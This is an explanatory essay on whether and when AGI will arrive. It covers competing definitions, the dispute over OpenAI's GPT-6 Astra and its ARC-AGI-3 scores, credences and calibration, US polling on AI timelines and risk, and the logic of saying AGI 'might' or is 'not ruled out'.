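# Will advanced AI arrive? What the public believes, and how sure a speaker can be

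## What is being asked, and what it means to be sure

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as a human. Musser recalls in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent* that in the 1990s it was the goal of a small group of researchers whom most of their field thought eccentric. In 2026 the largest technology companies are pursuing it, and journalists, politicians, investors and others who have no part in building it regularly have to say whether it will arrive. People often say "AGI might come." Few would object to that sentence, partly because it can answer four different questions.

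The speaker may mean that such a machine can exist, because nothing in physics or in the nature of thought rules it out. Ben Goertzel, one of the early AGI researchers, is confident of at least this. He tells Musser that the human level of intelligence is "an arbitrary point" and that there is no reason for machines to stop short of it. Or the speaker may mean that present methods can produce AGI. Those methods centre on large language models (LLMs), which companies train to predict the next word of a text and then train further on particular kinds of task. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and a persistent critic of the AI companies, doubts that they are enough. R&D World, in *OpenAI says 70% to AGI* (2026), reports his view that scaling, the practice of improving models with more data and more computing power, is an empirical trend that has already begun to fade. Someone who agrees with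 him can still think AGI is possible by another route. The speaker may also have a date in mind, such as 2035. And since September 2026, when executives of two companies announced that AGI was here, some people who say "might" are wondering whether it has already come.

The answers constrain one another. If AGI has already come, present methods can produce it, and if present methods can produce it, it can exist. So nobody can consistently be surer that AGI is here than that present methods suffice, or surer that it will come by 2035 than that it is possible. These implications don't hold in reverse, so a person can be certain that AGI is possible and still doubt that it will come by 2035.

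### How the definition changes the answer

Whether someone says AGI has arrived can depend on what the machine is supposed to do. In March 2026, the podcaster Lex Fridman asked Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia, whether AI could, within five to twenty years, start a technology business and grow it until it was worth $1 billion. Fridman offered this as the meaning of AGI, and Huang answered that it had been achieved already. He added, according to Fortune (2026), that Fridman had said a billion and had not said "forever". In the same conversation, Huang put the odds of 100,000 such AI agents building a company like Nvidia at 0%, according to R&D World.

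Few researchers accept the billion-dollar test. A stricter standard requires the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, and Roytburg (2026) describes it as widely cited in *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared*. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) shows how one might test for something similar. It grades GPT-4 and GPT-5 ability by ability, using the theory behind most modern clinical intelligence tests, which divides human intelligence into broad abilities and many narrow ones, such as induction and associative memory. OpenAI, which makes those models, defines AGI in economic terms in its Charter, as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work" (quoted in Goldstuck, *AI is now superior to humans*).

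By some definitions, AGI arrived years ago. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google treats generality and level of skill as separate dimensions. A pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, while the first LLMs were barely articulate but general, since one could ask them almost anything. He tells Musser that AGI therefore arrived with language. Joscha Bach, another of the early researchers, replies in effect that a system that has to consume the whole internet to learn is missing some part of general intelligence. Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus go further in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, saying that claims of arrival depend on weakening a definition that had been fairly stable and that required flexible competence in unfamiliar situations.

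Transformative AI, unlike AGI, is defined by its effects. It is AI that would change society about as much as the industrial revolution did, or more. ("Advanced AI" is a convenient term for AGI, transformative AI and anything beyond them.) AGI could exist for years without being transformative if firms were slow to adopt it or governments restricted it. The blogger Scott Alexander, in *My AI Opinions*, separates the two by estimating the time between AI being able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs and AI actually doing half of them. He gives a 50% chance that this will take less than ten years.

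Basil Halperin, an economist at the University of Virginia, looks for signs of transformative AI in real interest rates, meaning rates after inflation. By his rule of thumb, as Roytburg reports it, each extra percentage point of economic growth should add about a point to real rates, so an economy growing at 10% a year would have real rates near 10%. Real rates have risen three to four points since 2021, and Halperin attributes part of the rise to AI spending, but he sees nothing close to explosive growth. Real rates are evidence of what investors expect, and investors can be wrong, but they bear on transformative AI in a way that test scores do not.

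### The dispute over GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026. Greg Brockman, the company's president, ended the press briefing by saying "Welcome to the AGI era." Axios's *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that he said he personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI but left users to decide whether Astra qualified. When reporters pressed him, he called AGI a "mission concept or spiritual concept". OpenAI's launch page contains no claim to have reached AGI, as Goldstuck points out. Three days after the release, Huang, whose company's chips OpenAI had used to train the model, wrote that AGI had arrived. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) observes that neither man specified a definition, test or threshold.

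The most quoted figure came from ARC-AGI-3, a set of small turn-based puzzle worlds without instructions. The player has to explore, work out the goal, learn how the world behaves and plan a way through. Humans can solve all of them. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the test, reports a score of 62.7% with its Standard harness and 99.9% with its Provider Adapter harness. A harness is the software that connects a model to a test and determines what the model can carry over from one step to the next. The Standard harness is the same for every company's models and lets a model keep only the visible notes it chooses to write. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves Astra's hidden reasoning between steps and compresses long histories, using features that OpenAI designed for the purpose. Even within the Standard harness, Astra's score ranged from 17.5%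 to 62.7%, depending on how much reasoning the testers allowed.

Many reports compare Astra's 99.9% with the 7.8% scored by OpenAI's earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* explains that this comparison mixes two harnesses, and admits that the outlet had made the same mistake. On the Standard harness, Astra scored 62.7% against Sol's 7.8%, which is still an enormous jump. The 62.7% shows how Astra compares with other models on equal terms, while the 99.9% shows what it can do with OpenAI's own harness. The Standard score probably matters more for the question of AGI, since ARC Prize believes that a future AGI should be able to solve the test under Standard conditions.

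But even a perfect score on those puzzles would not have settled whether Astra is AGI. ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can, and it wrote of Astra that "we are not claiming that it is AGI". It explained that the puzzle worlds, unlike the real world, are closed and deterministic, so the same move in the same position always has the same result. The foundation was still impressed. With the Provider Adapter, Astra needed fewer moves than the median human on 96% of levels, although ARC Prize had expected this kind of efficiency to keep distinguishing people from machines.

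Marcus raised a related objection on the day of the release. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (Marcus, 2026), he calls the model a genuine advance and the ARC result great, but no proof of AGI. He cares about whether the ability is robust enough to hold up in open-ended tasks where answers are hard to check, and he suspected that it was not. He called this judgement very tentative; sceptics had had no early access to the model. He also pointed to ten tasks that he and Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI researcher, had bet on at the end of 2024. As far as he knew, no AI had yet managed any of them.

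Forrester, a consultancy, counts Astra as AGI by its own definition. Its *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* replies that several of the ten tasks look more like superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability. This objection has some merit, since one task is to write an Oscar-calibre screenplay, which hardly any well-educated adult could do. It is weaker for two others that Roytburg lists, laughing at the right moments in a film and mastering a new video game within hours, because ordinary people do both all the time.

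The argument has since moved to other systems. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Ethan Mollick, who writes about AI at work, asks whether a newer Anthropic model is as good as most human experts at most intellectual work on a computer, and answers "almost". He notes that this definition already leaves out the physical world, dealings with other people and most actual jobs. Then, on November 20, 2026, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge announced that he had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers, with the company's model Claude. El Cronista's *Elon Musk, Tesla and SpaceX chief, on AI* (2026) reports that Musk declared superintelligence had arrived, without naming a model or giving specific evidence. The AI researcher Yann LeCun answered that no car can yet drive itself in all conditions, a skill most 17-year-olds learn in about 20 hours of practice. NDTV's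 *AI's Mathematical Feat Sparks Superintelligence Debate Between Elon Musk, AI 'Godfather'* (2026) reports applause from scientists but no independent check of the proof.

Much of this disagreement is about what "AGI" means. But whether Astra's abilities carry over to tasks other than closed puzzles is a factual question that testing can answer. If AGI means performing virtually any cognitive task at human level, the public evidence up to November 2026 does not show that it has arrived.

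### What the science lacks

Part of the difficulty is that present systems have different strengths and weaknesses from a person's. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of expert-level mathematics problems. In the same month, GPT-5.6 moved Halperin's old playlists from one music service to another at his request, but he told Roytburg that he had to supervise it for three hours. Later in the autumn, the best score on a test of reliable factual recall was 54 on a scale from −100 to +100, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (2026).

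A theory of intelligence might say what to make of such a profile, but researchers have not agreed on one. Even the everyday notion shifts: the psychologist Anna Ivanova remarks, in IEEE Spectrum's *Will We Know Artificial General Intelligence When We See It?*, that people once took a head full of facts for a hallmark of intelligence and now, with facts easy to look up, prize quick reasoning more. Nor is there an agreed measure of the distance to AGI. Earlier in 2026 Brockman said that he was "70 to 80% there", which sounds like a measurement. But AGI Society finds no generally accepted empirical test for AGI, and without one there is no scale for the percentage to be a percentage of. (It is not a probability either. Someone could think that 80% of the road lies behind us and that the remainder is impassable.)

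Researchers also only partly understand why large models can do what they do. Developers trained the early LLMs to predict words and found that they could perform tasks no one had directly trained them to do. Agüera y Arcas's explanation is that predicting text well requires a good deal of knowledge about the world. That is plausible, but it isn't enough to predict which abilities the next model will have. Even the people at ARC Prize, who study exactly this, guessed wrong about efficiency.

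### Degrees of belief

If the science cannot settle the question, people can still be more or less sure of the answer. A credence is a degree of belief expressed as a probability from 0 to 1. For example, a person with a credence of 0.7 in a claim would think 70 cents a fair price for a ticket that pays a dollar if the claim is true. The statement "AGI might come" is compatible with a credence of 0.02 and with one of 0.98, though how listeners interpret "might" is a separate question.

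*My AI Opinions* gives a fuller statement. Alexander defines AGI as AI intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs, and gives it a 25% chance of arriving by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045. Though he doesn't say so, these numbers imply a 25% chance that it arrives between 2027 and 2034, and a 25% chance that it arrives after 2045 or never. To be consistent, he must also give at least a 75% chance that AGI is possible.

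A probability can describe either chance or what a person knows. Before someone throws a fair die, the probability of a six is one in six, and no amount of study will improve on that. Whether the word "river" occurs on page 50 of a printed novel is already settled, but people can still be unsure of it. Someone who has not read the book might have a credence of 0.2, and a friend who half remembers the scene might have 0.9. Both could be reasonable, because the numbers describe what each of them knows. Once they check the page, both credences will become 0 or 1.

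Whether AGI can exist already has a definite answer, but we don't know it. The same is largely true of whether present methods can produce it. The date of its arrival depends partly on facts like these and partly on chance, such as whether a war interrupts the supply of chips or somebody happens on a missing idea. Some of the doubt about whether AGI has already arrived is about what the term means, which a speaker can resolve by picking a definition before giving a probability.

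People can be wrong about how sure to be, as well as about the facts. Calibration is how well someone's stated probabilities match outcomes. When a well-calibrated person gives each of many claims a 70% chance, about 70% of them come true. Someone who is "99% sure" of many things and wrong about a fifth of them is overconfident, whether they predicted that things would arrive or that they wouldn't. Calibration can only be judged over many claims. AGI will arrive once or not at all, so whether or not it arrives in 2034, that outcome alone couldn't show that a 50% forecast was wrong.

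The last term is the prior, the probability a person starts from before weighing detailed evidence. For example, two people might start with priors of 20% and 2% that present methods can produce AGI. Both read about Astra's puzzle scores and judge that such a result was three times as likely if present methods can produce AGI as if they can't (an invented figure, for illustration). Each therefore multiplies their odds by three. The first person's odds rise from 1:4 to 3:4, a probability of about 43%, and the second's rise from 1:49 to 3:49, or about 6%. They agree on how strong the evidence is, but they still reach very different probabilities because their priors were different.

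## What the public says about whether and when advanced AI will come

Most people form a view of advanced AI without studying it, and opinion polls are the main record of what they think. Pollsters have asked Americans again and again since 2025 whether AI worries them. They have asked much less often whether machines as capable as people will ever exist, or when. The few answers to those two questions conflict, which suggests that many respondents had no settled view until a pollster asked for one. (All the polls below are American.)

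### Will it arrive?

The most direct evidence comes from *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025), published by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns for tighter control of AI. The polling firm Bryson Gillette questioned 2,000 US adults online between September 29 and October 5, 2025 (*Opinions on Advanced AI Development*, 2025). Respondents first read a description of "expert-level AI", which is close to AGI and means autonomous systems that perform as well as skilled experts across a wide range of tasks and learn entirely new skills on their own. They also read about "superhuman AI", which would "significantly exceed the best human performance across virtually all cognitive tasks".

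Of these respondents, 75% thought that expert-level AI would be developed, 15% thought that something would prevent it, and 10% were not sure. For superhuman AI, the figures were 67%, 23% and 11%. Bryson Gillette counts people who expect the technology to fall short together with people who expect the government to stop it, so not everyone in the 15% thinks that human-level machines are impossible. The descriptions may have raised the 75%, because even respondents who had never thought about the subject had just read that Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta were actively working on expert-level AI.

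YouGov (2026) asked instead about 22 particular tasks. Between March 31 and April 2, 2026, it asked 1,099 adult citizens how good they thought AI would be at these tasks in ten years, compared with people who do them for a living. Each person saw a random 15 of the tasks and could choose from five answers, from "much better than people" to "much worse than people", or say "not sure". YouGov also asked how capable AI is now. It had asked the ten-year question once before, when it surveyed 1,122 adult citizens on August 8–11 (YouGov, 2025). The table combines the answers "much better", "somewhat better" and "about equal".

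| Task | At least equal now (2026) | At least equal in a decade (2026) | At least equal in a decade (2025) | Not sure about the decade (2025, then 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translating languages | 67% | 64% | 76% | 10%, 16% |
| Creating software | 54% | 55% | 64% | 17%, 22% |
| Conducting scientific research | 43% | 47% | 56% | 17%, 20% |
| Driving cars | 30% | 42% | 46% | 14%, 16% |
| Running a business | 29% | 33% | 37% | 16%, 22% |
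| Making complex ethical decisions | 22% | 25% | 26% | 15%, 19% |

These people sound much more sceptical than the Future of Life Institute's respondents. More than half expected AI to match professionals within a decade on only five of the 22 tasks: translation, software, weather forecasting, stock-market forecasting and content recommendations. Only a third expected it to match people at running a business. Yet the other survey's description of expert-level AI included managing corporate strategy and carrying out business plans over several years, and three-quarters of that sample said such AI would be developed. Some of the 75% may have been thinking of a date more than ten years away, but about half of the sample expected expert-level AI within two years. A likelier explanation is that people readily agree that a technology with a name and several large companies behind it will arrive,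 but find it harder to picture a machine running a firm or judging a court case.

People's answers about AI today and AI in ten years are also surprisingly close. Slightly fewer people thought AI would match professional translators in a decade than thought it already does. They are unlikely to expect translation software to get worse, so they may have been giving their general opinion of AI both times rather than making a forecast.

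Expectations also fell on 21 of the 22 tasks between August 2025 and April 2026, while the share of respondents who answered "not sure" rose on all 22. AI systems improved over those months, so the public was not simply responding to changes in the technology. Some of the change may come from the questionnaire, since the earlier respondents rated every task and the later ones rated 15.

A third series concerns sentient AI, meaning AI with the capacity to feel. Sentience is different from intelligence, and a machine might have either without the other, but the series is useful because it measures whether people think such AI is possible at all. In November and December 2024, Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis (2026), in *Prolific Data May Misestimate Some AI Attitudes*, asked a nationally representative sample of 1,099 Americans whether sentient AI is possible; 35% said yes, 25% said no and 40% were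 not sure. Their organisation, the Sentience Institute, had asked the question in 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and got 35%, 24% and 42%. The totals barely changed over those three years, even though millions of people began talking to machines in that time.

### When?

The polling firm Bryson Gillette also asked "When do you think the following will be developed?" Respondents could choose "already exists", one of six answers from "1-2 years" to "never", or "not sure". According to the Future of Life Institute, 49% expected expert-level AI within two years and 49% expected superhuman AI within five. Bryson Gillette writes that "very few" chose "never" for either. The institute calls superhuman AI "slightly farther off", but Bryson Gillette, in its summary, calls the timeline for superhuman AI "much longer" than the one for expert-level AI.

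The Sentience Institute's surveys produce similarly early dates. Pauketat and colleagues report that the public expects sentient AI, general intelligence and superintelligence within two to five years. Their question on sentience begins "If you had to guess, how many years from now", and the Sentience Institute reports that the median answer in 2023 was five. Because the question asks for a guess, someone who is unsure whether sentient AI is possible can still give a number. The answers give some indication of which dates come to mind, but a median of five years doesn't show that the public is convinced sentient machines are five years away.

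### Why worry is not a forecast

Most of the headlines come from poll questions about fear. The Quinnipiac University Poll reported in *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (September 30, 2026) that 73% of American adults were very (38%) or somewhat (35%) concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. In October 2026, a poll by ABC News, the Washington Post and Ipsos found that 33% saw a high risk of extinction. Neither poll included a question about whether such AI will exist.

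Suppose one person thinks there is a 10% chance of superhuman AI in her lifetime and a 50% chance that it would be a catastrophe if it came. She could sensibly call herself very concerned about the resulting 5% chance of catastrophe. Her neighbour is 95% sure that superhuman AI is coming, but he is not concerned at all because he thinks it will cure diseases and do no harm. A poll about worry would count her as taking advanced AI seriously and him as not, though he is far more confident that it will arrive.

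The answer scale matters here too. Fox News asked 1,004 registered voters between February 28 and March 2, 2026 about AI eventually taking control of humans, and found 52% extremely or very concerned and 47% not very or not at all concerned. Fox's scale had no "somewhat" option, which accounts for almost half of Quinnipiac's 73%. In mid-September, CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reported that most Americans worry about AI models acting on their own to harm people, based on a sample of 2,051 adults. In the same week, Public First asked 2,064 adults for Politico how large the risk to humanity is. According to The Blaze's *Poll* (2026), 17% said that AI will almost certainly destroy humanity, 20% saw a significant risk and 26% a moderate one.

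The 17% who gave the extreme answer must believe that AI will become powerful enough to destroy humanity, or that people will use it to do so. We can't infer what the other 83% believe about whether advanced AI will arrive, because they include people who think it will never exist, people who think it will be safe, and people who have no idea.

### What a "not sure" option does

The share of people who say they don't know depends partly on whether the pollster offers that answer. Quinnipiac's concerned and unconcerned groups add up to 98%, which leaves 2% without an answer. YouGov listed "not sure" as an option, and between 16% and 23% chose it when asked about the next decade, depending on the task. Offering the option probably explains some of this difference, but it can't explain all of it, because it is easier to know whether you are worried than to know what AI will do in 2036. Pew Research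 Center (2026) found in June that 33% of Americans were unsure even about a question on the present, whether the United States or China is further ahead in AI.

For *Pseudo-Opinions on Public Affairs* (1980), George Bishop and colleagues asked people in the Cincinnati area about a "Public Affairs Act" that did not exist. About a third gave an opinion, and far fewer did so when the interviewer first asked whether they had one. People who don't know the answer still look for something to base a reply on, such as a word in the question, the tone of recent news or a general feeling about the government. In a poll on AGI, they could rely on a list of companies that are building it.

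Reporting can have the same effect. In a 2018 Brookings survey of 2,021 people, which the research group AI Impacts includes in its list of older polls, 19% said robots were very likely to take over most human activities within 30 years, 33% said somewhat likely, 23% said not very likely and 25% were not sure. In total, 52% of the sample thought it likely, but the figure rises to 69% if an editor drops the people who weren't sure. Both figures are correct, but a reader who sees only the second can't tell that a quarter of the sample was unsure.

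The drawback of offering "not sure" is that some people who lean one way will choose it because it is quick or feels modest, and the pollster then doesn't learn which way they lean. "Not sure" also isn't the same as a credence of 0.5. Someone who chooses it may think AGI is fairly probable, may think the chances are even, or may never have considered the matter. Pollsters could tell these people apart by asking for a probability and, separately, whether they have thought about the question before, but hardly any polls do both.

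### The public and the experts on the same question

Comparisons between the public and experts usually fail because the two groups answered different questions. The best-known example is in *High-level machine intelligence*, by GovAI, a research centre on AI policy. In 2018 GovAI asked 2,000 Americans for the probability that machines would be able to do almost all economically relevant tasks better than the median human at each task. The median answers were 54% by 2028, 70% by 2038 and 88% by 2068. The individual forecasts, combined into one curve, crossed 50% in 2026. The forecasts of AI researchers, whom another team surveyed in 2016, reached 50% only in 2061.

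The experts, however, had answered a harder question, about machines better than all humans at all tasks. GovAI doubts that this explains a gap of 35 years. One of its reasons is that the gap is so large, which is fair. The other is a 2017 pilot study in which Americans also gave early dates. GovAI presents the pilot as using the experts' definition, but the definition it quotes describes computers with "the intelligence of an average human being", which is easier to meet. The pilot therefore doesn't show that Americans would have given early dates for the harder question. Better evidence comes from the 2018 sample, where everybody had the same wording. The 195 people with degrees in computer science or engineering gave a median of 73% for 2068, against 88% for everyone else. The two groups' medians for 2038 were the same.

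The year 2026 is nearly over, and machines of this kind have not visibly arrived, though a 50% forecast allows for that.

The Forecasting Research Institute avoided the problem of definitions in June 2026 by asking three groups the same question: in what year will AI succeed 80% of the time at tasks that take a person eight hours? The public's forecast was 2037, the experts' was 2030, and that of superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting contests, was 2028. The public now expects this milestone seven years later than experts do, whereas in 2018 it expected human-level machines decades earlier than experts did. The public may have grown more cautious relative to experts. Or the difference may come from the questions, because people asked about "machines that can do almost everything" might think of films and headlines, while an 80% success rate at eight-hour tasks might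 make them think of an ordinary working day and everything that goes wrong in it.

The second explanation has some support from the Future of Life Institute survey, in which 49% expected superhuman AI within five years, by the autumn of 2030. A machine that far exceeds the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks could surely manage eight hours of office work four times out of five. Yet the public in the other study expected that much easier milestone in 2037. Differences between the samples could explain part of this gap, but are unlikely to explain all of it. People probably made up both dates on the spot from whatever the wording suggested, so a speaker who quotes either as "what the public expects" is partly reporting the effect of the wording.

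Experts and the public may understand the same question differently. An expert who reads about "80% success on 8-hour tasks" will know of test results on that scale and extend the trend, while most members of the public have never seen a chart of such results. The comparison therefore shows that the groups would give different dates, but not that they disagree about how fast AI is improving.

### Where these views come from

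Many people now have some experience of AI on which to base their views. In July 2026, YouGov (2026) asked 1,110 adult citizens to compare AI with humans on three kinds of question. For questions that need factual knowledge, 44% said AI was better and 18% said it was worse. The figures were 33% and 28% for complex reasoning, and 25% and 37% for creativity. For each kind, people who use AI a lot were more likely to say it was better. In a poll for The Economist run from May 29 to June 1, YouGov (2026) found that 48% of adults under 45 thought AI reasons at least as well as humans, compared with 31% of those aged 45 and over.

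People who use AI are also more likely to have an opinion about it. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a survey of 1,320 adults in June and July. Asked about AI's impact on the country over the next ten years, 15% of those who had not used AI in the past month were not sure, compared with 5% of heavy users. Among the non-users, 54% expected a negative impact, compared with 29% of heavy users. These results don't show that using AI changes people's minds, since people who think AI is good may use it more for that reason.

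Experience with AI may also lower people's estimates. Alongside their representative sample, Pauketat and colleagues surveyed 1,510 people through Prolific, a website that recruits volunteers for research. In this group, 64% had had a conversation with an AI or robot, compared with 29% of the representative sample. Fewer of them were unsure whether sentient AI already exists (25% against 38%), and more said that it doesn't (64% against 45%). The Prolific group was also better educated, more liberal and less religious, so familiarity may not be the cause. But seeing a chatbot make silly mistakes could plausibly make people more doubtful that AI is sentient.

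Science fiction is a popular explanation for what people expect from AI, and the Sentience Institute lists it, with the mass media, among the things that drive opinion. Its effect is hard to isolate because the institute's survey uses a single question to ask how often people see material about AI in films, television, news, product descriptions and academic papers. The role of news is clearer. Bryson Gillette finds that Americans get their information about AI mainly from social media, traditional news and science communicators. People who hear of AGI mostly when an executive announces it, or when a researcher resigns in protest, are likely to overestimate how common such announcements and resignations are.

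People's trust in AI companies affects what they make of the companies' announcements. Only 24% of Americans have a lot of trust or some trust in the leaders of AI companies, according to the Quinnipiac University Poll, and Sentience Institute found that 23% trusted the companies in 2023. A sceptical writer at Android Central argues that the companies want people to believe their product is magical, and that machinery is not intelligent. It is reasonable to discount a claim of AGI from someone who is selling it, but the claim is still weak evidence in favour, so it is a mistake to think AGI less likely because an untrusted executive has announced it. No poll described here measures how often people make this mistake.

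These views are only moderately stable. The Annenberg Public Policy Center interviewed most of its respondents twice, about four months apart, and the correlation between their first and second answers on AI's impact was 0.64. A correlation of 1 would mean that everyone kept their place relative to everyone else.

### How much people think they know

In March 2026, 45% of Americans told the Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) that they knew a great deal or a good amount about AI, and only 1% gave no answer. Psychologists have good reason to distrust such self-ratings. *The Misunderstood Limits of Folk Science* (2002), by Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil, describes an "illusion of explanatory depth", in which most people think they understand a zip or a flush toilet until they have to explain how it works. In the first of the paper's twelve studies, 16 graduate students at Yale rated, from 1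 to 7, how well they understood various devices and other phenomena. They rated their understanding lower after writing out, step by step, how a few of these worked.

The effect was much stronger for explanations than for facts, procedures or the plots of films. It could therefore be strong for AGI, since a view about whether machines can think is partly a view about how thinking works. But Rozenblit and Keil also found the illusion most robust for things with visible mechanisms, because people mistake seeing the parts for knowing how they work. A language model has no visible parts, so many people may realise that they don't understand it.

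In *Knowledge Overconfidence Is Associated with Anti-Consensus Views on Controversial Scientific Issues* (2022), Nicholas Light and colleagues reported five studies covering seven issues on which scientists largely agree, such as the safety of genetically modified food, as well as attitudes to COVID-19. Participants stated their position, rated their own understanding and took a test of scientific knowledge. Those most opposed to the consensus had the lowest test scores and the highest opinion of their own knowledge. The result doesn't apply directly to AGI, because scientists have no consensus on whether or when it will arrive. Someone who is sure either way might be overconfident, and these studies give no reason to suspect one side more.

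The Bryson Gillette survey asked people to rate their own knowledge of AI and also scored them on 16 questions about what AI can already do. Among those who claimed advanced or expert knowledge, 25% thought that expert-level AI would be prevented, which is close to the 26% among the lowest scorers and well above the 8% among the highest. People who claimed advanced or expert knowledge were also the least likely to say they weren't sure (about 4%, compared with roughly 22% of those who claimed no knowledge).

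This is suggestive, but the test favors people inclined to credit AI with more abilities. On several questions, the correct answer was that AI can already do something, so these people would tend both to score well and to expect expert-level AI. The published results also don't compare each person's self-rating with their own score and forecast, a comparison Light's team could make.

Michael Chromik and colleagues have found the illusion of explanatory depth in people using AI. In *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!* (2021), they gave non-technical users explanations of individual decisions by a model, in one study with 40 participants and another with 107. The users became less confident that they understood the model when the researchers examined their understanding. But these studies concerned how an existing system works. There seems to be no experiment in which people state how likely AGI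 is, try to explain step by step how it would come about or what would stop it, and then state the probability again. If explaining a forecast reduces confidence as explaining a zip does, some of the confident people on both sides would become less sure.

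## The step from "not ruled out" to "likely"

Someone who has lost confidence in a forecast about AGI can still say that AGI is "not ruled out." This means that AGI is compatible with everything the speaker knows, which requires only a probability above zero. "Likely" requires a probability above one half. Someone who gives AGI by 2035 one chance in a thousand and someone who gives it a 49% chance can both say that it isn't ruled out, and both should deny that it is likely.

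"Not ruled out" also differs from "likely" in that it can apply to several incompatible outcomes at once. Hardly anyone can rule out either that AGI will arrive by 2035 or that it won't, but nobody can consistently think both are likely. Scott Alexander, whose forecast gives a 25% chance that AGI will arrive in the years from 2027 to 2034, can't rule out 2029, 2030 or 2031, but he can't think any one of them likely either. He still thinks AGI will probably arrive by 2045, because the probabilities of the separate years add up.

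### Whose knowledge "might" describes

Philosophers call this kind of possibility epistemic, because it depends on what somebody knows. The PhilPapers entry *Epistemic possibility* roughly defines something as possible in this sense if the relevant people don't know that it is false. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Modality* compares it to a murder investigation. At first the detective has little evidence and many suspects, and she crosses them off as she learns more. The butler either did it or didn't, so when she crosses him off, only her information has changed.

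Epistemic possibility therefore varies from person to person. Someone who doesn't know his grandmother's travel plans can truthfully say that she may be in Venezuela, while a cousin who has heard that she cancelled the trip cannot. In general, the less people know, the more things they can truthfully say might be true. A person who has never read about AI can truthfully say that AGI might arrive next week, that it might already exist, and that the laws of physics might forbid it. An engineer may know enough to rule out some of these.

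The encyclopedia's example from mathematics shows how little such a statement tells us about the world. Goldbach's conjecture states that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. Nobody has proved or refuted it, so it might be true and it might be false. But a mathematical truth could not have been otherwise, so one of those two "possibilities" is in fact impossible. Similarly, "nothing I know rules out a thinking machine" doesn't imply that nothing in physics rules one out. That would take an argument about physics and about thought. (Goldbach also shows that "a probability above zero" is a slight simplification. Under the standard axioms, a mathematical falsehood has probability zero however little anyone knows about it.)

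Philosophers disagree about whose knowledge determines whether a "might" claim is true. Suppose Katie says that Laura might be in the living room, and Julia, who knows that Laura flew to Hungary that morning, tells her that she can't be. Katie would admit that she was wrong. If "might" described only what Katie knew when she spoke, she would have nothing to take back. Ian Hacking goes further. In his example, the mate of a salvage ship makes mistakes in working from an old log and says that a wreck may lie in a certain bay. A more careful reading would have shown that the wrecked ship went down at least thirty miles further south. Hacking thinks the mate said something false, although nobody alive knew better, because the information was available. Keith DeRose's account fits both examples. On his view, "it is possible" is true only if nobody in the relevant community knows otherwise and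 they have no relevant way of finding out. The context determines who belongs to the community and which ways of finding out are relevant.

A columnist who writes that present methods might produce AGI may mean that she knows of no reason why they can't. Or she may mean that researchers, with all their test results, haven't ruled it out either. That claim is much more informative, but she would have to check it. Even then, she would not be claiming that present methods are likely to produce AGI.

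Whether a claim is ruled out also depends on how much evidence that requires. If it requires a logical proof, surveillance footage of the butler committing the murder doesn't rule out his innocence, and anybody can say "I might be standing on the moon right now." Some accounts avoid this by counting a claim as possible only if its probability, given what the speaker knows, meets a threshold. With a threshold of 1%, "AGI might arrive by 2035" would mean that the chance is at least 1%. That makes the sentence informative, but someone who is 99% sure that AGI won't arrive by then could still say it.

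### Conceivable, so probable; unproven, so false

People make two opposite mistakes when they reason from "not ruled out". One is to treat anything conceivable as probable. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor ask how readers would react if they predicted an 80% chance that aliens will land on Earth within ten years. Readers would ask for evidence, and the fact that nobody can rule out a landing wouldn't support the 80% estimate.

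Narayanan and Kapoor contrast this with asteroids. Astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and can model how the frequency of impacts falls as their energy rises, so they can estimate the frequency of impacts much larger than any they have seen. The resulting probability is low, but it rests on something. (Narayanan and Kapoor go on to oppose the use of numbers for AI catastrophe in public policy.)

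With AGI, the mistake of treating "not ruled out" as "likely" is usually less obvious. A speaker may describe in detail how a laboratory discovers a new learning method, trains a model with it and has AGI by 2030. Every part is conceivable, and the detail makes the story easier to picture. But added detail never raises a story's probability and usually lowers it. AGI by 2030 through a new learning method can't be more probable than AGI by 2030, since the general claim is also true if AGI arrives some other way.

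The downward mistake is to treat what is unproven as false. Alexander describes it in *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy* (2023), using an example from the early days of the coronavirus. People worried that the virus in Wuhan could spread from human to human. Doctors searched the literature, found that nobody had studied the question, and said there was no evidence that it could. There was also no evidence that it couldn't, and it turned out that it could. Alexander plays the story for laughs at the doctors' expense, but his point about the inference is sound, because "no evidence" can mean either that people looked and found nothing or that nobody has looked.

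Alexander thinks it is reasonable to doubt that an untested drug cures cancer, because most things don't cure cancer. That doubt is based on a fact about drugs in general, so someone who says "there is no evidence that AGI is coming" needs a comparable fact about AGI before concluding that it isn't coming.

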